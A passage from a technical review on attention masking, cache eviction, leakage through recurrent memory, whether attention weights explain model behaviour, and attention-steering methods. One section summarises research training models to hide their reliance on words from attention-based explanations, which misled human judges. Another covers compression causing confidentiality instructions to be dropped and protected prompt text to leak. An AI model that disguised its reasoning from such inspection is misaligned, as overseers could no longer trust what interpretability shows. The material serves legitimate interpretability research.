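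Some kinds of instruction failed much sooner than others as compression increased. With StreamingLLM, a method that keeps only the first few tokens and the most recent ones, Llama3 almost always followed instructions about language at low compression, but it quickly got worse at this as compression rose. The order in which different kinds of instruction failed also changed at lower compression when a prompt contained several instructions than when it contained one, so the inherent difficulty of the instructions can't be the only reason some failed sooner.

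This happens partly because eviction methods remove more of some instructions than of others. Chen and colleagues combined an instruction to keep the prompt confidential with task instructions. When the confidentiality instruction came first, most methods evicted more of it than of the task instructions. At intermediate compression, the models still did the task well but often disclosed text they were supposed to protect. At very high compression, they disclosed less because they had also lost that text. Reversing the order protected confidentiality better but made task performance fall quickly.

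Evicting equal shares of both instructions helped, as did protecting a few important words from eviction. The researchers scored each change by averaging the gain in task accuracy and the reduction in disclosure, both on a scale from 0 to 1. Equal shares raised the score on Llama3 by 0.22 for StreamingLLM but by only 0.006 for another method, H2O. All 20 combinations of model, method and fix improved, although in five the stated spread was larger than the improvement. An even split is not enough by itself. K-Norm came closest to one without correction but performed poorly because it chose the wrong tokens within each instruction.

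These failures to follow an evicted instruction do not prove that it has no influence. The retained tokens that came after the instruction could attend to it before it was evicted, so they may still carry traces of it that are too weak to make the model comply.

### Text written while the span was visible

Masked text can still influence an answer through the model's own earlier output. Suppose a prompt includes the remark "a colleague thinks the answer is B", and the model writes a paragraph of reasoning before it answers. If the mask stops only the answer tokens from attending to the remark, the remark can still affect the answer through the reasoning, which the model wrote while the remark was unmasked.

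*CASE* (2026), a method for making answers depend on the stated reasoning, gives a precise version of what such a mask guarantees. Let $z$ be an instruction, $y$ the answer, and $h$ the cached states of the reasoning tokens. With the answer tokens unable to read the instruction in any head or layer,

$$p(y\mid z,h)=p(y\mid h)$$

Once $h$ is fixed, the instruction has no further influence. But $h$ itself depends on the instruction, so the equation rules out only direct influence.

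The reasoning carries the instruction's influence in both its cached keys and values and its wording. An experimenter can remove this influence from the keys and values by processing the same reasoning again with the instruction masked throughout, but the wording stays the same. If the model wrote "B looks right" because of the colleague's remark, those words remain even when the remark is masked. The influence can also be implicit, since the remark may have led the model to examine option B first.

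To exclude the remark completely, the experimenter has to apply the mask before the model writes anything and keep it on for every token. The model may then write quite different reasoning.

### Layers that carry a running memory

The proof relies on attention being the only operation that moves information between positions. Some recent models replace most of their attention layers with recurrent layers, which summarise everything so far in a matrix of fixed size and update it at each token. In simplified form, the update is

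$$M_t=M_{t-1}A_t+b_t$$

where $A_t$ determines how much of the old memory survives and $b_t$ is what the new token adds. Suppose the memory is a single number that keeps 90% of its value at each step. If a masked word adds 1 to it, about 0.35 remains ten tokens later. There is no separate entry for the word, so an attention mask has nothing to block.

*Exact Record Omission in Delta Attention* (Ramesh, 2026) measured this leak in Kimi Linear, a model with 48 billion parameters, 20 recurrent layers and 7 attention layers. Ramesh built 40 short collections of invented administrative records, each with one record to remove, three to keep, and 128 or 1,024 tokens of further text. The record to remove contained a distinctive code. After the model had read everything, Ramesh tried several ways of removing the record and asked the model for the code.

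He also ran a more sensitive test. For three fixed prompts, he compared the log-probability that the model assigned to the correct code with the log-probability in a run that had never included the record. In the table, "lift" is the difference per token. The AUC is the chance that the code scores higher in a randomly chosen context that had contained the record than in one that never had. An AUC of 0.5 means the scores don't distinguish the two kinds of context.

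| Method | Exact answers (of 40) | Lift (nats per token) | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 3.24 | 1.000 |
| Instruction to forget the record | 33 | 3.12 | 1.000 |
| Correcting the recurrent memory | 40 | 3.19 | 1.000 |
| Masking attention to the record | 0 | 0.49 | 0.740 |
| Masking and correcting the memory | 0 | 0.018 | 0.519 |
| Replay without the record | 0 | 0 | 0.500 |

In all 40 contexts, masking stopped the model from giving the code, but each token of the code was still about 1.6 times as likely as it would have been without the record (a lift of 0.49). Someone who checked only the answers would have missed this influence. With a threshold set on 40 other contexts, the test identified 12 of the 40 masked contexts and wrongly flagged 3 of the 40 that had never contained the record.

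This leak is modest because detecting it requires access to the model's probabilities and a candidate code to test, and Ramesh doesn't show that anyone could recover an unknown code. The leak still rules out exclusion, which allows no difference.

To correct the recurrent memory, he saved the change that the record had made to it, calculated how later updates would have transformed that change, and subtracted the result. With the mask in place, this removed about 96% of the remaining lift, so most of the influence that got past the mask depended on the recurrent memory. Without the mask, the same correction lowered the lift only from 3.24 to 3.19, because the attention layers could still read the record. Assigning recurrence a fixed share of the record's influence would be misleading, because attention and recurrence can largely substitute for each other.

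The mask also started only after the model had processed the later text with the record visible, so that text's entries in the attention cache could hold traces of the record too. The correction didn't change those entries, and they may account for some of the remaining lift of 0.018. Other possible sources are small convolution states, which the correction also didn't change, and errors in the correction itself.

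Such errors are hard to avoid because the record changes how the model processes everything after it. If $\Delta_t$ is the difference between the memories with and without the record, then

$$\Delta_t=\Delta_{t-1}A_t+F_t$$

where $A_t$ comes from the run with the record, and $F_t$ is the new difference that arises because the same later token now produces a different update. Ramesh illustrates this with memories of 2 and 1 just after the record. If the next token adds 1 in the first run and 0 in the second, the memories become 3 and 1. Subtracting the original difference of 1 gives 2, which is still too high.

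In the 40 contexts, the correction removed almost all of the remaining lift, even though it left a difference in the recurrent memory about 70% as large as the original. This suggests that the size of a difference in memory is a poor guide to how much of the code the model can still use.

For hybrid models, *What the Model Cannot See* combines the mask with a second pass that handles the recurrent state. The proof holds only if positions outside the span use a recurrent state computed without the span.

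### Masking compared with deletion

Deleting a text before the model processes it also removes its length and position, but it changes the prompt in ways that masking doesn't. All later tokens shift to earlier positions, and those that came right after the deleted text now follow something else.

Goodall and colleagues compared deletion with masking on 325 claims from student essays, each supported by two premises. They estimated how much information a premise gave about a claim by measuring how much more probable it made the claim's words. The estimate for the first premise averaged 0.84 bits per token with deletion and 6.68 with masking. They report that masking inflated the estimates by 5.5 to 5.9 bits per token, although the averages they list differ by 5.4 to 5.8.

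The inflation also changed the conclusion about the information that the premises provided only in combination, which averaged +0.32 bits per token with deletion and −0.09 with masking. The two methods agreed on its sign in only 41% of cases.

Goodall and colleagues attribute the inflation to the masked premises, which still push the claim to later positions. This probably isn't the whole explanation, because each masked estimate compares two runs in which the claim has the same position. All three estimates (one for each premise and one for both) use the same baseline, in which the claim can attend to neither premise, and all three rose by similar amounts. The model probably predicted the claim unusually badly in that baseline, perhaps because the mask also blocked an attention sink. If so, the abnormal baseline inflated the estimates, even though the mask did hide the premises from the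 claim.

For conversations, the same researchers prefer masking a speaker's messages to deleting them, because deletion would change the internal states of all later messages. That is reasonable for measuring direct influence. But removing all of the messages' influence requires those states to change, because they would otherwise still carry information from the messages.

### The cost of replay

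When someone identifies the unwanted text only after the model has processed it, removing its influence exactly requires replay. The system returns to a state saved before the text, skips the text, and reprocesses everything that came after it.

| Method | Guarantee | What can still leak | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masking from the start, for all outside positions | In a pure transformer, the output is the same for any content of equal length | Length and position | The span must be known in advance, and the model still processes it |
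| Masking or eviction after caching | New tokens can't read the span directly | Later tokens' cached states and wording | Very low |
| Deletion before processing | The output is the same as for a prompt without the span | Nothing from the span itself | Lower than processing the full prompt |
| Replay | The state is the same as if the recorded conversation had never included the span | Later messages that repeat or reflect it | Processing all later text again, and storing saved states |

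Ramesh found that replay matched a run without the record in all 80 contexts he tested, including the 40 he had used to set the threshold. Every memory and cache array he compared was identical, as were the next-token logits. In principle the two runs must match, because both process the same tokens from the same state, but the test shows that the software did this without error. Replay works for recurrent layers as well as attention.

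Full recomputation takes longer when more text follows the removed span. If $p$ tokens come before the span and $s$ tokens after it, each head in each layer computes about $s(p+s/2)$ attention scores, which is 60 million for 1,000 tokens before and 10,000 after. *KVEraser* instead computes substitute entries for the span, which takes only about 105,000 scores if the span is 100 tokens long. In tests by Li and colleagues, the time for full recomputation rose 17.6-fold as texts grew from 1,000 to 32,000 tokens, while the time for their approximate method rose by 29.6%.

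Saving states more often makes replay faster but takes more storage. In a conversation of 128 records, Ramesh found that processing the text after the oldest record took 6.70 seconds, almost as long as starting again, which took 6.77 seconds. With a state saved at every record, the average over nine positions was 3.49 seconds and the states took 5.22 GiB. Keeping every sixteenth state reduced storage to 0.36 GiB and raised the estimated average to 3.89 seconds. These storage figures cover the recurrent and convolution states but not the attention cache.

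Replay keeps the later messages unchanged. If a user asks an assistant to remove a password that the assistant has quoted in a later reply, replay processes the quotation again. Removing this influence would require regenerating the later replies, which Ramesh discusses but didn't test. Even regenerating them couldn't undo any actions the assistant had already taken in other software because of the deleted text.

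## What do attention experiments show about which text a model used?

Researchers often mask or reweight attention to find out which text a model relied on, rather than to control its output. They typically infer either that the model used the text because the output changed, or that it didn't because the output stayed the same. Either inference can be wrong. Debate over these inferences began in 2019, with much simpler networks than today's language models.

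### The dispute over attention as explanation

*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) tested a then-common type of text classifier. A BiLSTM, a recurrent network that reads a text in both directions and passes a running state from word to word, computed a vector for each word. A single attention layer took a weighted average of these vectors, and a final layer turned the average into a prediction. Many papers had presented the attention weights as showing which words were responsible for the prediction. Jain and Wallace argued that, if this were true, the weights should agree with other measures of word importance, and different weights should lead to different predictions.

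"Attention is not Explanation" compared attention weights with two other measures of each word's importance and found weak agreement. The measures were the gradient of the prediction with respect to the word and the change in the prediction when the word was deleted. The paper compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. On IMDB film reviews, a BiLSTM's attention weights agreed with gradients at about 0.37 and with deletion at about 0.30. With a simpler network that processed each word separately, agreement with gradients rose to about 0.65. The paper suggests that the BiLSTM caused the weak agreement, because its vector at one word can hold information from all the others.

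Next, they changed the attention weights but left the BiLSTM's vectors unchanged. They shuffled each text's weights 100 times, and the prediction often barely changed, even when one word had originally held most of the attention. They also searched for weights that were as different as possible from the originals but kept the prediction within 0.01, and often found weights with almost no overlap. For one negative review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the alternative weights highlighted "was". The exception was detecting diabetes in hospital notes, where shuffling the weights changed the positive predictions a great deal, probably because a few words are enough to identify the diagnosis.

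The structure of these classifiers makes such results likely. Apart from a constant, the logit is

$$z=\sum_j a_j\,g_j,\qquad g_j=\theta\cdot h_j$$

where $h_j$ is the vector at word $j$ and $\theta$ holds the final layer's parameters. If the BiLSTM has spread the verdict over the whole text, the $g_j$ are all similar and any weights give the same logit. If only a few words have a high $g_j$, as in the diabetes notes, moving attention away from them matters. Even when the $g_j$ vary, a review of average length has 179 weights, which only have to sum to 1 and produce the same logit. That leaves 177 dimensions of freedom.

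In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied that Jain and Wallace unsurprisingly found alternative weights, since they had so much freedom in choosing them and searched separately for each text. They also objected that no trained model had produced those weights. The attention layer learns together with the rest of the network, so weights imposed from outside don't explain how the network works as well as the learned weights do. They accepted the evidence that attention correlates poorly with other measures.

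They then tested whether the tasks needed attention by training the same classifiers with equal attention weights on every word. The table gives F1, an accuracy measure with a maximum of 1.

| Task | Learned weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes in hospital notes | 0.775 | 0.706 |
| Type of anaemia in hospital notes | 0.938 | 0.899 |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 0.902 | 0.879 |
| Film reviews (SST) | 0.831 | 0.822 |
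| Hockey or baseball posts | 0.942 | 0.934 |
| World or business news | 0.964 | 0.960 |

Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped the last two tasks because attention made almost no difference on them. If a classifier does equally well without learned attention weights, shuffling those weights can't show much about whether attention explains predictions on other tasks.

Another experiment suggests that the learned weights were not arbitrary. Wiegreffe and Pinter used the BiLSTM's weights in a simpler network that processed each word separately. On IMDB, this network scored 0.905 with the BiLSTM's weights, 0.888 with weights it learned itself and 0.863 with equal weights. They also trained a second BiLSTM to match the first one's predictions while attending to different words. On IMDB it did so with quite different weights, but the simpler network scored only 0.700 with them. On the anaemia task, however,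 the alternative weights worked as well in the simpler network as the originals.

Jain and Wallace's searches show that predictions depended only loosely on the exact attention weights. A highly weighted word may still have been important, because the representations of neighbouring words still contained everything the BiLSTM had copied from it.

Serrano and Smith used an easier test, asking only whether the weights correctly ranked the attention layer's own inputs, whatever those inputs contained. In one set of classifiers, the final attention layer weighted the sentences of a text, usually ten or fewer. Serrano and Smith removed the sentence with the largest weight and, for comparison, a random one. In 84% to 90% of texts, depending on the dataset, neither removal changed the predicted class. In 8% to 12%, only the removal of the most-attended sentence changed it. They point out that a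 question about sport may contain several sentences that each reveal the topic.

They also removed items in order of attention weight until the model's predicted class changed. This usually took fewer removals than a random order, but often more than ordering the items by gradient. In 10 of the 16 models that mixed information between words, the gradient order needed fewer removals than the attention order for more than half of the texts.

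Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, showed that a model can rely on words to which it gives almost no attention. They added a penalty to the training objective,

$$-\lambda\log(1-\mu)$$

where $\mu$ is the attention mass on a list of forbidden words and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. One task was to identify a person's gender from a biography, with labels that came directly from the pronouns. The penalty lowered a BiLSTM's attention mass on the pronouns from 96.8% to less than a millionth of a percent, but its accuracy stayed at 100%. Without pronouns in the text, a BiLSTM reached only 63.3%.

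When Pruthi and colleagues then set the remaining weights on the pronouns to zero, the BiLSTM was still more than 99% accurate, because the neighbouring vectors also contained information about the pronouns. The accuracy of a network without a BiLSTM fell to about 50%. Its vectors for the pronouns had grown much longer during training, which made up for their small weights. A vector with a weight of 1% contributes as much as an ordinary vector with a weight of 100% if it is 100 times as long.

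The method also fooled people. Pruthi and colleagues showed three graduate students the attention weights of models that predicted whether someone was a physician or a surgeon, partly from gender. The students judged that gender had influenced 66% of the predictions when they saw ordinary weights and 0% when they saw manipulated weights.

### From classifiers to transformers

Transformers also mix information between words, which makes it harder to tell from attention weights which text a model used. Some positions act as relay tokens, meaning they carry information copied from other positions. A large weight on "city" in layer 20 may matter because of what that position copied from "Oslo".

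The results of flattening or shuffling the weights apply less directly to transformers. In the 2019 classifiers, the BiLSTM moved information between words and the attention layer only averaged the results, so the network still worked with equal weights. In a transformer, only attention moves information between positions, so equal weights in every head and layer would be far more disruptive. The closest counterpart to the 2019 tests is changing the final position's weights in a late layer. Even so, some transformer tasks may not need input-specific weights either. As the first section described, replacing attention patterns with constant ones lowered the performance of several pretrained models by only 8% on average.

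A transformer head also leaves less room for alternative weights, because they have to reproduce a whole vector, not one number, to keep the head's output the same. If the value vectors have 128 components, the weights must meet 129 conditions, including summing to 1. With up to 129 tokens, the original weights are normally the only solution. With more tokens, other solutions always exist, although they may be very close to the original.

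*Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing*, a 2021 review, describes a broader set of tests in which attention weights agreed with other importance measures and human judgement on tasks with two input sequences, but not on tasks with one. A prompt with a document and a question resembles the two-sequence tasks more than a film review does. But the tests didn't establish that this agreement holds in a model with dozens of layers, so it would be optimistic to expect it there.

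Pruthi and colleagues included one transformer, BERT, and its results were similar. With the penalty, it gave the pronouns less than 0.001% of its attention and identified gender with 99.9% accuracy. In every layer, they had blocked attention between the pronouns and the other words, so the other words couldn't act as relay tokens. They didn't trace how BERT still identified gender. The result shows that a tiny weight isn't proof that a word went unused. It isn't evidence that ordinary models have misleading weights, because developers don't normally train models to hide their attention.

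### If the output does not change

If a prompt says twice that Ana lives in Oslo, masking either sentence alone may leave the answer unchanged even though the model used both. An unchanged answer therefore supports only the conclusion that the masked sentence wasn't necessary for that answer, given the rest of the prompt.

Even this conclusion may be wrong if other tokens still relay the sentence's content, if later layers compensate for its loss, or if the output probability stays near 1 despite a large drop in the logits.

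A component can also appear unnecessary because of what else the experimenter has removed. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, using a four-layer model with 67 million parameters. They masked small pieces of the model's weight matrices rather than attention weights, but the problem is the same. For the text "< u , v", the model gave the closing bracket ">" a probability of 0.547. They identified 158 pieces that seemed to matter for this prediction. From this set, they removed the ones the second attention layer used to write its output at "v", and they varied how they treated the pieces outside the set.

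| Pieces outside the set | Probability of ">" without that attention output |
|---|---|
| All removed | About 1.000 |
| Removed in whatever combination did the most damage | 0.021 |

With all the other pieces removed, attention in that layer seemed irrelevant, probably because most of the remaining pieces specialised in closing brackets and nothing was left to make a different token more likely. Choosing the most damaging combination could exaggerate a component's importance, so the 0.021 is weak evidence by itself. But removing the same layer's attention output from the intact model lowered the probability to 0.015, which agrees with the 0.021 result.

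The same problem appeared with "The princess lost her crown". Six pieces of the network alone gave "her" a probability of 0.895, higher than the full model's 0.586. Switching the most damaging combination of other pieces back on reduced that probability to below 0.0005. The six pieces could produce the word but couldn't suppress its competitors. Likewise, if a model still gives the same answer after an experimenter masks all but a few attention connections, those connections are sufficient in the reduced model, but the full model may depend on many others.

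### If the output changes

Masking text can change a model's output even if the model didn't need that text, because the mask increases the weights on all the other tokens and may produce internal states that never occurred in training. If the model then answers badly, the experimenter can't tell whether it needed the masked text or the mask disrupted its computation in some other way. Bogdan and colleagues list this as a limitation of their masks.

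Wiegreffe and Pinter raised a related objection to attention weights that no trained model had produced. Unnatural states usually make the output change more, so they are a serious alternative explanation when imposed weights change a prediction, but a poor reason to dismiss a result where the prediction stays the same.

Even when the model did use the text, the change in output may represent only part of its influence. Let $s$ be a sentence that affects a later output $y$, and let $b$ be the text that the model wrote between them. A masking experiment usually keeps $b$ fixed and measures

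$$p(y\mid s\text{ hidden},\,b)$$

If the model had written a different sentence $s'$, it might also have continued differently. The probability of $y$ would then be

$$\sum_{b'}p(b'\mid s')\;p(y\mid s',b')$$

The first expression leaves out the sentence's influence on what the model wrote next. Masking a sentence such as "Let me check that another way" may have almost no effect, because the check is already in the text, but if the model hadn't written that sentence, it might never have found its mistake.

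### Masked sentences in reasoning traces

Bogdan and colleagues compared these two kinds of influence in 20 reasoning traces from a model with 14 billion parameters. The traces averaged 144 sentences and comprised a correct and an incorrect solution to each of ten difficult maths problems. For each sentence, they measured how much masking it changed the next-token probabilities in every later sentence. They also had the model regenerate the trace from that sentence onwards 100 times. They compared how often each later sentence reappeared, at least in meaning, when the model kept the original sentence and when it replaced it with something different.

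The two methods agreed only slightly. Their rank correlation averaged 0.20 (95% confidence interval 0.12 to 0.27) and was positive in 19 of the 20 traces. For sentences fewer than five apart, it was 0.34. One method's ranking therefore accounts for about 4% of the variation in the other's overall, and about 12% for nearby sentences.

Bogdan and colleagues consider these correlations substantial given that the methods measure partly different things and resampling is noisy. If a later sentence appears in half of 100 reruns, chance gives that estimate a standard error of 5 percentage points. They also argue that resampling should agree better with masking at short distances, where less of the influence passes through the text in between. The higher correlation at short distances fits this explanation, but it could also occur because nearby effects are larger and easier to measure. The correlation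 can't show how much of the disagreement comes from indirect influence and how much from the mask disrupting the model.

Attention weights did about as well without any intervention. Some heads concentrate their attention on a few sentences, and the sentences that received more of this attention tended to have larger effects under resampling, with a correlation of 0.22. This correlation is based on each sentence's overall effect rather than its effect on one particular later sentence, so it isn't a direct comparison of the two methods.

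Masking was more useful for finding links between particular sentences. In one trace, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first multiplied five digits by four to get 20, but the right answer is 19 because the leading 6 needs only three binary digits. Masking linked sentence 12 (the decision to check the answer) to sentence 43 (the recognition that the two answers disagreed) and sentence 66 (the explanation of the error). Resampling instead singled out sentence 13, where the model began a different calculation and its chance of reaching the right answer rose sharply.

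Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, measure influence by deleting text instead of masking attention. Their method, AttriCoT, divides the prompt and reasoning into units such as sentences, deletes some of them and fits a linear model to the results:

$$\ell_t=\gamma_t+\sum_{s<t}\beta_{s,t}\,I_s$$

Here $\ell_t$ is the average log-probability of the tokens in unit $t$, $I_s$ is 1 if the earlier unit $s$ is present and 0 otherwise, and $\beta_{s,t}$ is the estimated influence of $s$ on $t$.

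By default, AttriCoT deletes each unit once, by itself. The linear model then fits the data exactly, and $\beta_{s,t}$ is the fall in log-probability after deleting $s$ (ignoring an optional penalty on large coefficients). The causal model adds information beyond these individual differences only when the experimenter also deletes units together. Suppose two sentences state the same fact, and the log-probability of the answer is −4 when both are missing and 0 otherwise. Deleting them separately gives each an influence of 0. If the experimenter adds the joint deletion and fits the model to all four cases, each sentence gets an influence of 2.

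A version of AttriCoT that also deleted random pairs of units, with as many pairs as single deletions, scored less than 1% better on a set of maths word problems. With 100 units there are 4,950 pairs, so 100 random pairs cover only 2% of them and would usually miss the two sentences that matter. The small gain therefore doesn't show that duplicates are rare.

Wei and colleagues tested each method by deleting the units it ranked highest, up to a fifth of the earlier text, and measuring how much the log-probability of the later text fell. Higher scores in the table are better. The last row shows a method that needs less compute. It masks attention to a unit in only one layer and estimates the effect on the logits without running the later layers.

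| Method | Llama 8B | Qwen 14B | Qwen3 8B, distilled | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttriCoT | 231.0 | 216.7 | 138.6 | 166.6 |
| Scoring from *Thought Anchors*, best version | 195.6 | 181.8 | 123.4 | 161.3 |
| Masking in one layer, best version | 107.1 | 111.4 | 65.7 | 58.3 |

The test favours AttriCoT because it deletes text, as AttriCoT does. AttriCoT's lead nearly disappeared on logic puzzles, where the scoring method from Bogdan and colleagues' *Thought Anchors* was slightly ahead for one model. Masking a single layer scored only 35% to 51% as high as AttriCoT. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that this shortcut ignores how a unit changes the keys and values of the text after it. It also skips the later layers, so the low scores don't isolate the effect of masking, but they do show that a quick test at one layer is a poor substitute for removing the text.

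### Attention mass and causal importance

A text that receives much attention may have its main effect elsewhere in the network. Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026) found a clear case of this in *Progressive Cramming*. They optimised a single input vector until a model with fixed parameters could reproduce a long passage from it. Llama-3.1-8B reproduced 1,438 tokens on average. When they placed such a vector before an ordinary prompt, the model's accuracy at choosing the right continuation of a text fell from 61.9% to 40.8%. The vector also received 20% to 60% of the attention mass in some layers, so this attention was an obvious possible cause of the drop.

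Researchers masked attention to the vector in one layer at a time. The layers that attended to it most were late in the network, but masking any one of them made little difference. Masking the earliest layers made the model much worse at reproducing the passage but, if anything, more accurate on the ordinary task.

Because a null result from a single layer is weak evidence, Tarasov and colleagues also masked growing sets of layers from each end. Masking only the first several layers restored accuracy to normal, even though all the later layers could still read the vector. When they masked from the last layer backward, accuracy stayed low until the mask reached the early layers. They found the same pattern in two smaller models.

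This is strong evidence that the early layers caused the harm and that the heavy attention later on was a symptom. The vector had already affected the other positions by the time the late layers attended to it. It is unclear how often ordinary text behaves this way, since the researchers optimised the vector to force a particular output and no real word would produce that vector. The result also shows that a model can use an input that doesn't help it, since masking the early layers changed the output because the vector had been interfering.

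### Why a head attends where it does

Finding that an attention head copied information from a passage does not explain why it attended to that passage rather than another. The words that directed its attention there also influenced the output, even if the head copied nothing from them.

Researchers at Anthropic had run into this problem with attribution graphs, diagrams that trace how interpretable features inside a model influence one another and the output. To keep the influences linear, they held every attention pattern fixed at its value in the original run. The graphs therefore showed what information moved through the heads, but not what made the heads attend there. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) explains that for many prompts this left out the most important part of the computation.

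For example, researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku when the Second World War ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The original graph correctly traced the answer "B" to the letter B in the prompt, but it didn't show why the model copied B rather than A or C. The question and the date "1945" determined that choice by directing attention, and a graph that treats attention patterns as fixed omits their effect.

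Kamath and colleagues fill this gap by splitting up the attention score. If the residual stream at the reading position is a sum of parts $u_m$, and the one at the position it reads is a sum of parts $w_n$, then apart from scaling

$$s=\sum_m\sum_n u_m^{\top}\,W_{QK}\,w_n$$

where $W_{QK}$ combines the head's query and key matrices. Each term measures how much one pair of features contributed to the score. They also calculate how much each head contributed to each link in the graph, so that they know which scores to examine.

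In the war example, the important heads were responding to a "correct answer" feature at the option with 1945. The researchers checked this by suppressing the feature there and adding it to a wrong option, which changed the model's answer.

Fixed patterns were even less informative when the model was asked either whether a banana is yellow or whether it is red. In both cases, the graph traced the answer back to fairly generic features at the word "banana", but different heads had carried them. One group attended to "banana" when the colour matched, and another group when it didn't. When Kamath and colleagues replaced "yellow" with "red" only in the queries of these heads, the answer flipped from "Yes" to "No", so the colour word had its effect by determining which heads attended to "banana".

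Jain and Wallace's gradients had the same limitation, because they held the attention weights fixed when calculating the gradients. They also measured each word's importance by deleting it, which doesn't have this limitation. The deletion results agreed with attention about as poorly as the gradients did, so Jain and Wallace's conclusion doesn't depend on the gradients.

Holding attention patterns fixed also prevents other heads from changing where they attend in response to an intervention. Kamath and colleagues gave the model the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which it normally continues with "Sally". To stop it from predicting "Sally", they had to remove a feature from the keys at the earlier "Sally" in 3% to 10% of all heads. When they froze the attention patterns of the remaining heads, they needed to change fewer than half as many heads.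 They suspect that later heads start attending to "Sally" when earlier ones stop. This is more direct evidence of compensation through attention than the head ablations discussed earlier, but it comes from one prompt and they haven't studied it in detail.

The method explains attention scores rather than attention weights. A position with a score of 5 may receive nearly all the attention if the other scores are near 0, but very little if several others are 8. The researchers can examine the scores at all positions, but they have no automatic way to find the features that kept a head from attending elsewhere. Their features also miss parts of the residual stream, which obscured some of the paths they tried to follow.

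### Checks for a masking study

Masking passages one at a time misses duplicates, so researchers also need to mask several passages together. Testing every combination is impractical, since 20 sentences have more than a million subsets. It is more efficient to find passages that repeat or imply one another and mask those as a group.

Experimenters should also test masks of different scopes. They can compare blocking attention to the text from only the answer position with blocking it from all later tokens, and can extend a mask through the layers from both ends, as Tarasov and colleagues did. If only the wider mask changes the output, the text probably influenced the output through relay tokens. If a mask changes the output only when it includes the early layers, attention to the text in later layers was probably not important.

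The study needs random masks for comparison, to distinguish the effect of losing a particular text from the effect of disturbing the model in general. These should match the real mask in the number of tokens, heads and layers, and preferably in attention mass. A random mask over words that receive little attention shifts less attention to the other tokens, so it disturbs the head less and makes the real mask's effect look more specific than it is. Tarasov and colleagues used a similar control for their optimised vectors. On one test, an optimised vector reduced accuracy to nearly zero, while a random vector barely changed it.

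Results should include logits as well as probabilities. Serrano and Smith counted changed decisions, so a fall in probability from 0.99 to 0.60 would count as no effect. A logit difference would reveal the fall, while the probability shows whether it matters in practice. Measures of the total change in the next-token probabilities, such as the one Bogdan and colleagues used, don't show whether the model moved towards the answer or away from it.

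Finally, the experimenter should delete the text from the prompt and compare the result with that of masking it. In the table, masking stops all later tokens from attending to the text in every layer from the start, and a "large" effect is clearly larger than that of matched random masks or deletions.

| Effect of masking | Effect of deletion | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Large | Large | The output needed the text |
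| Large | Small | The mask disrupted the model |
| Small | Large | Removing the text changed the positions or structure of the prompt in a way that mattered |
| Small | Small | The output didn't need the text, given the rest of the prompt |

If the model wrote the later text itself, the experimenter also has to let it write a new continuation without the passage.

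## How do attention-steering methods work, and what does theory predict?

Attention steering raises a model's attention weights on text, usually an instruction, that a user wants to have more influence on the output. The user marks the text, and the method changes the attention weights while the model runs, without retraining it. Methods differ mainly in how much they raise the weights and in which heads.

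### The common formula

Most methods add a constant $B$ to the attention scores of the marked tokens. If a head gave those tokens an attention mass of $p$, the new mass is

$$p'=\frac{p\,e^{B}}{p\,e^{B}+1-p}$$

With $p=0.05$ and $e^B=10$, this gives 0.5/1.45, or about 0.34. The weight on every other token is divided by the same 1.45.

A bias of $B$ multiplies the odds $p/(1-p)$ by exactly $e^B$, where $p$ is the attention mass before the bias, so the same bias has very different effects on different heads. Multiplying the odds by ten raises a mass of 0.05 to 0.34, but a mass of 0.0001 only to 0.001.

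Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* that multiplying the weights by $m$ and then rescaling them is the same as adding $\ln m$ to the scores, so the formula also covers methods that multiply and rescale the weights.

The formula is exact for one head with fixed inputs, but it gives only the new attention mass. Whether the boost makes the intended answer more likely still depends on the value vectors.

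### PASTA

Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Tell Your Model Where to Attend*, introduced PASTA, which steers a small set of heads. In those heads, it multiplies the weights on all unmarked text by a factor $\alpha$ and rescales:

$$a'_{ij}=\begin{cases}a_{ij}/C_i & \text{if } j \text{ is marked}\\ \alpha\,a_{ij}/C_i & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}\qquad C_i=p+\alpha(1-p)$$

This is equivalent to a bias of $B=-\ln\alpha$. The researchers set $\alpha$ to 0.01, a hundredfold boost, which raises an attention mass of 0.05 to 0.84. They advise against setting it to 0, because the steered heads would then attend only to the marked text.

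Choosing which heads to steer takes a lot of computation. Zhang and colleagues steered one head at a time and measured performance on 1,000 training examples from each of four tasks. They ranked the heads for each task and kept those in the top $k$ on all four. LLaMA-7B has 1,024 heads, so this takes about four million test runs, but it only has to be done once per model.

With $k=400$, the search left 53 heads. If the four rankings had been unrelated, about 24 heads would have made all four lists by chance. The tasks therefore share some useful heads, but some of the 53 were probably selected by chance.

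Zhang and colleagues recommend steering 50 to 150 heads. When they steered every head, LLaMA-7B was worse at writing answers in JSON, a structured data format, than it was without steering. They think this amplified the instruction at the expense of other information the model needed.

### SpotLight

Venkateswaran and Contractor (2025), in *Spotlight Your Instructions*, avoid the search by steering all heads in all layers, but only where attention to the marked text is low. Their method, SpotLight, first computes the mass $p$ at each reading position. If $p$ is below a target $t$, it adds $B=\ln(t/p)$ to the marked tokens' scores. Substituting this into the common formula gives

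$$p'=\frac{t}{1+t-p}$$

With a target of 0.30 and a starting mass of 0.05, the boost is sixfold and the new mass is 0.30/1.25, or 0.24. Reaching 0.30 would take a boost factor of about 8.1. Guardieiro and colleagues write the rule in the same way but describe the target as a minimum that SpotLight enforces. Venkateswaran and Contractor's own proof places the new mass between $t/(1+t)$ and $t$, here between 0.23 and 0.30, so a steered head never exceeds the target and normally falls short of it.

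This may explain why performance fell sharply as they raised the target when they scaled the weights after the softmax to match it. They attribute the drop to changes in the shape of the attention distribution. But scaling all marked weights by one factor and rescaling the rest is the same operation as adding a bias. If they did this, performance more likely fell because this version reached the target, while SpotLight stayed below it.

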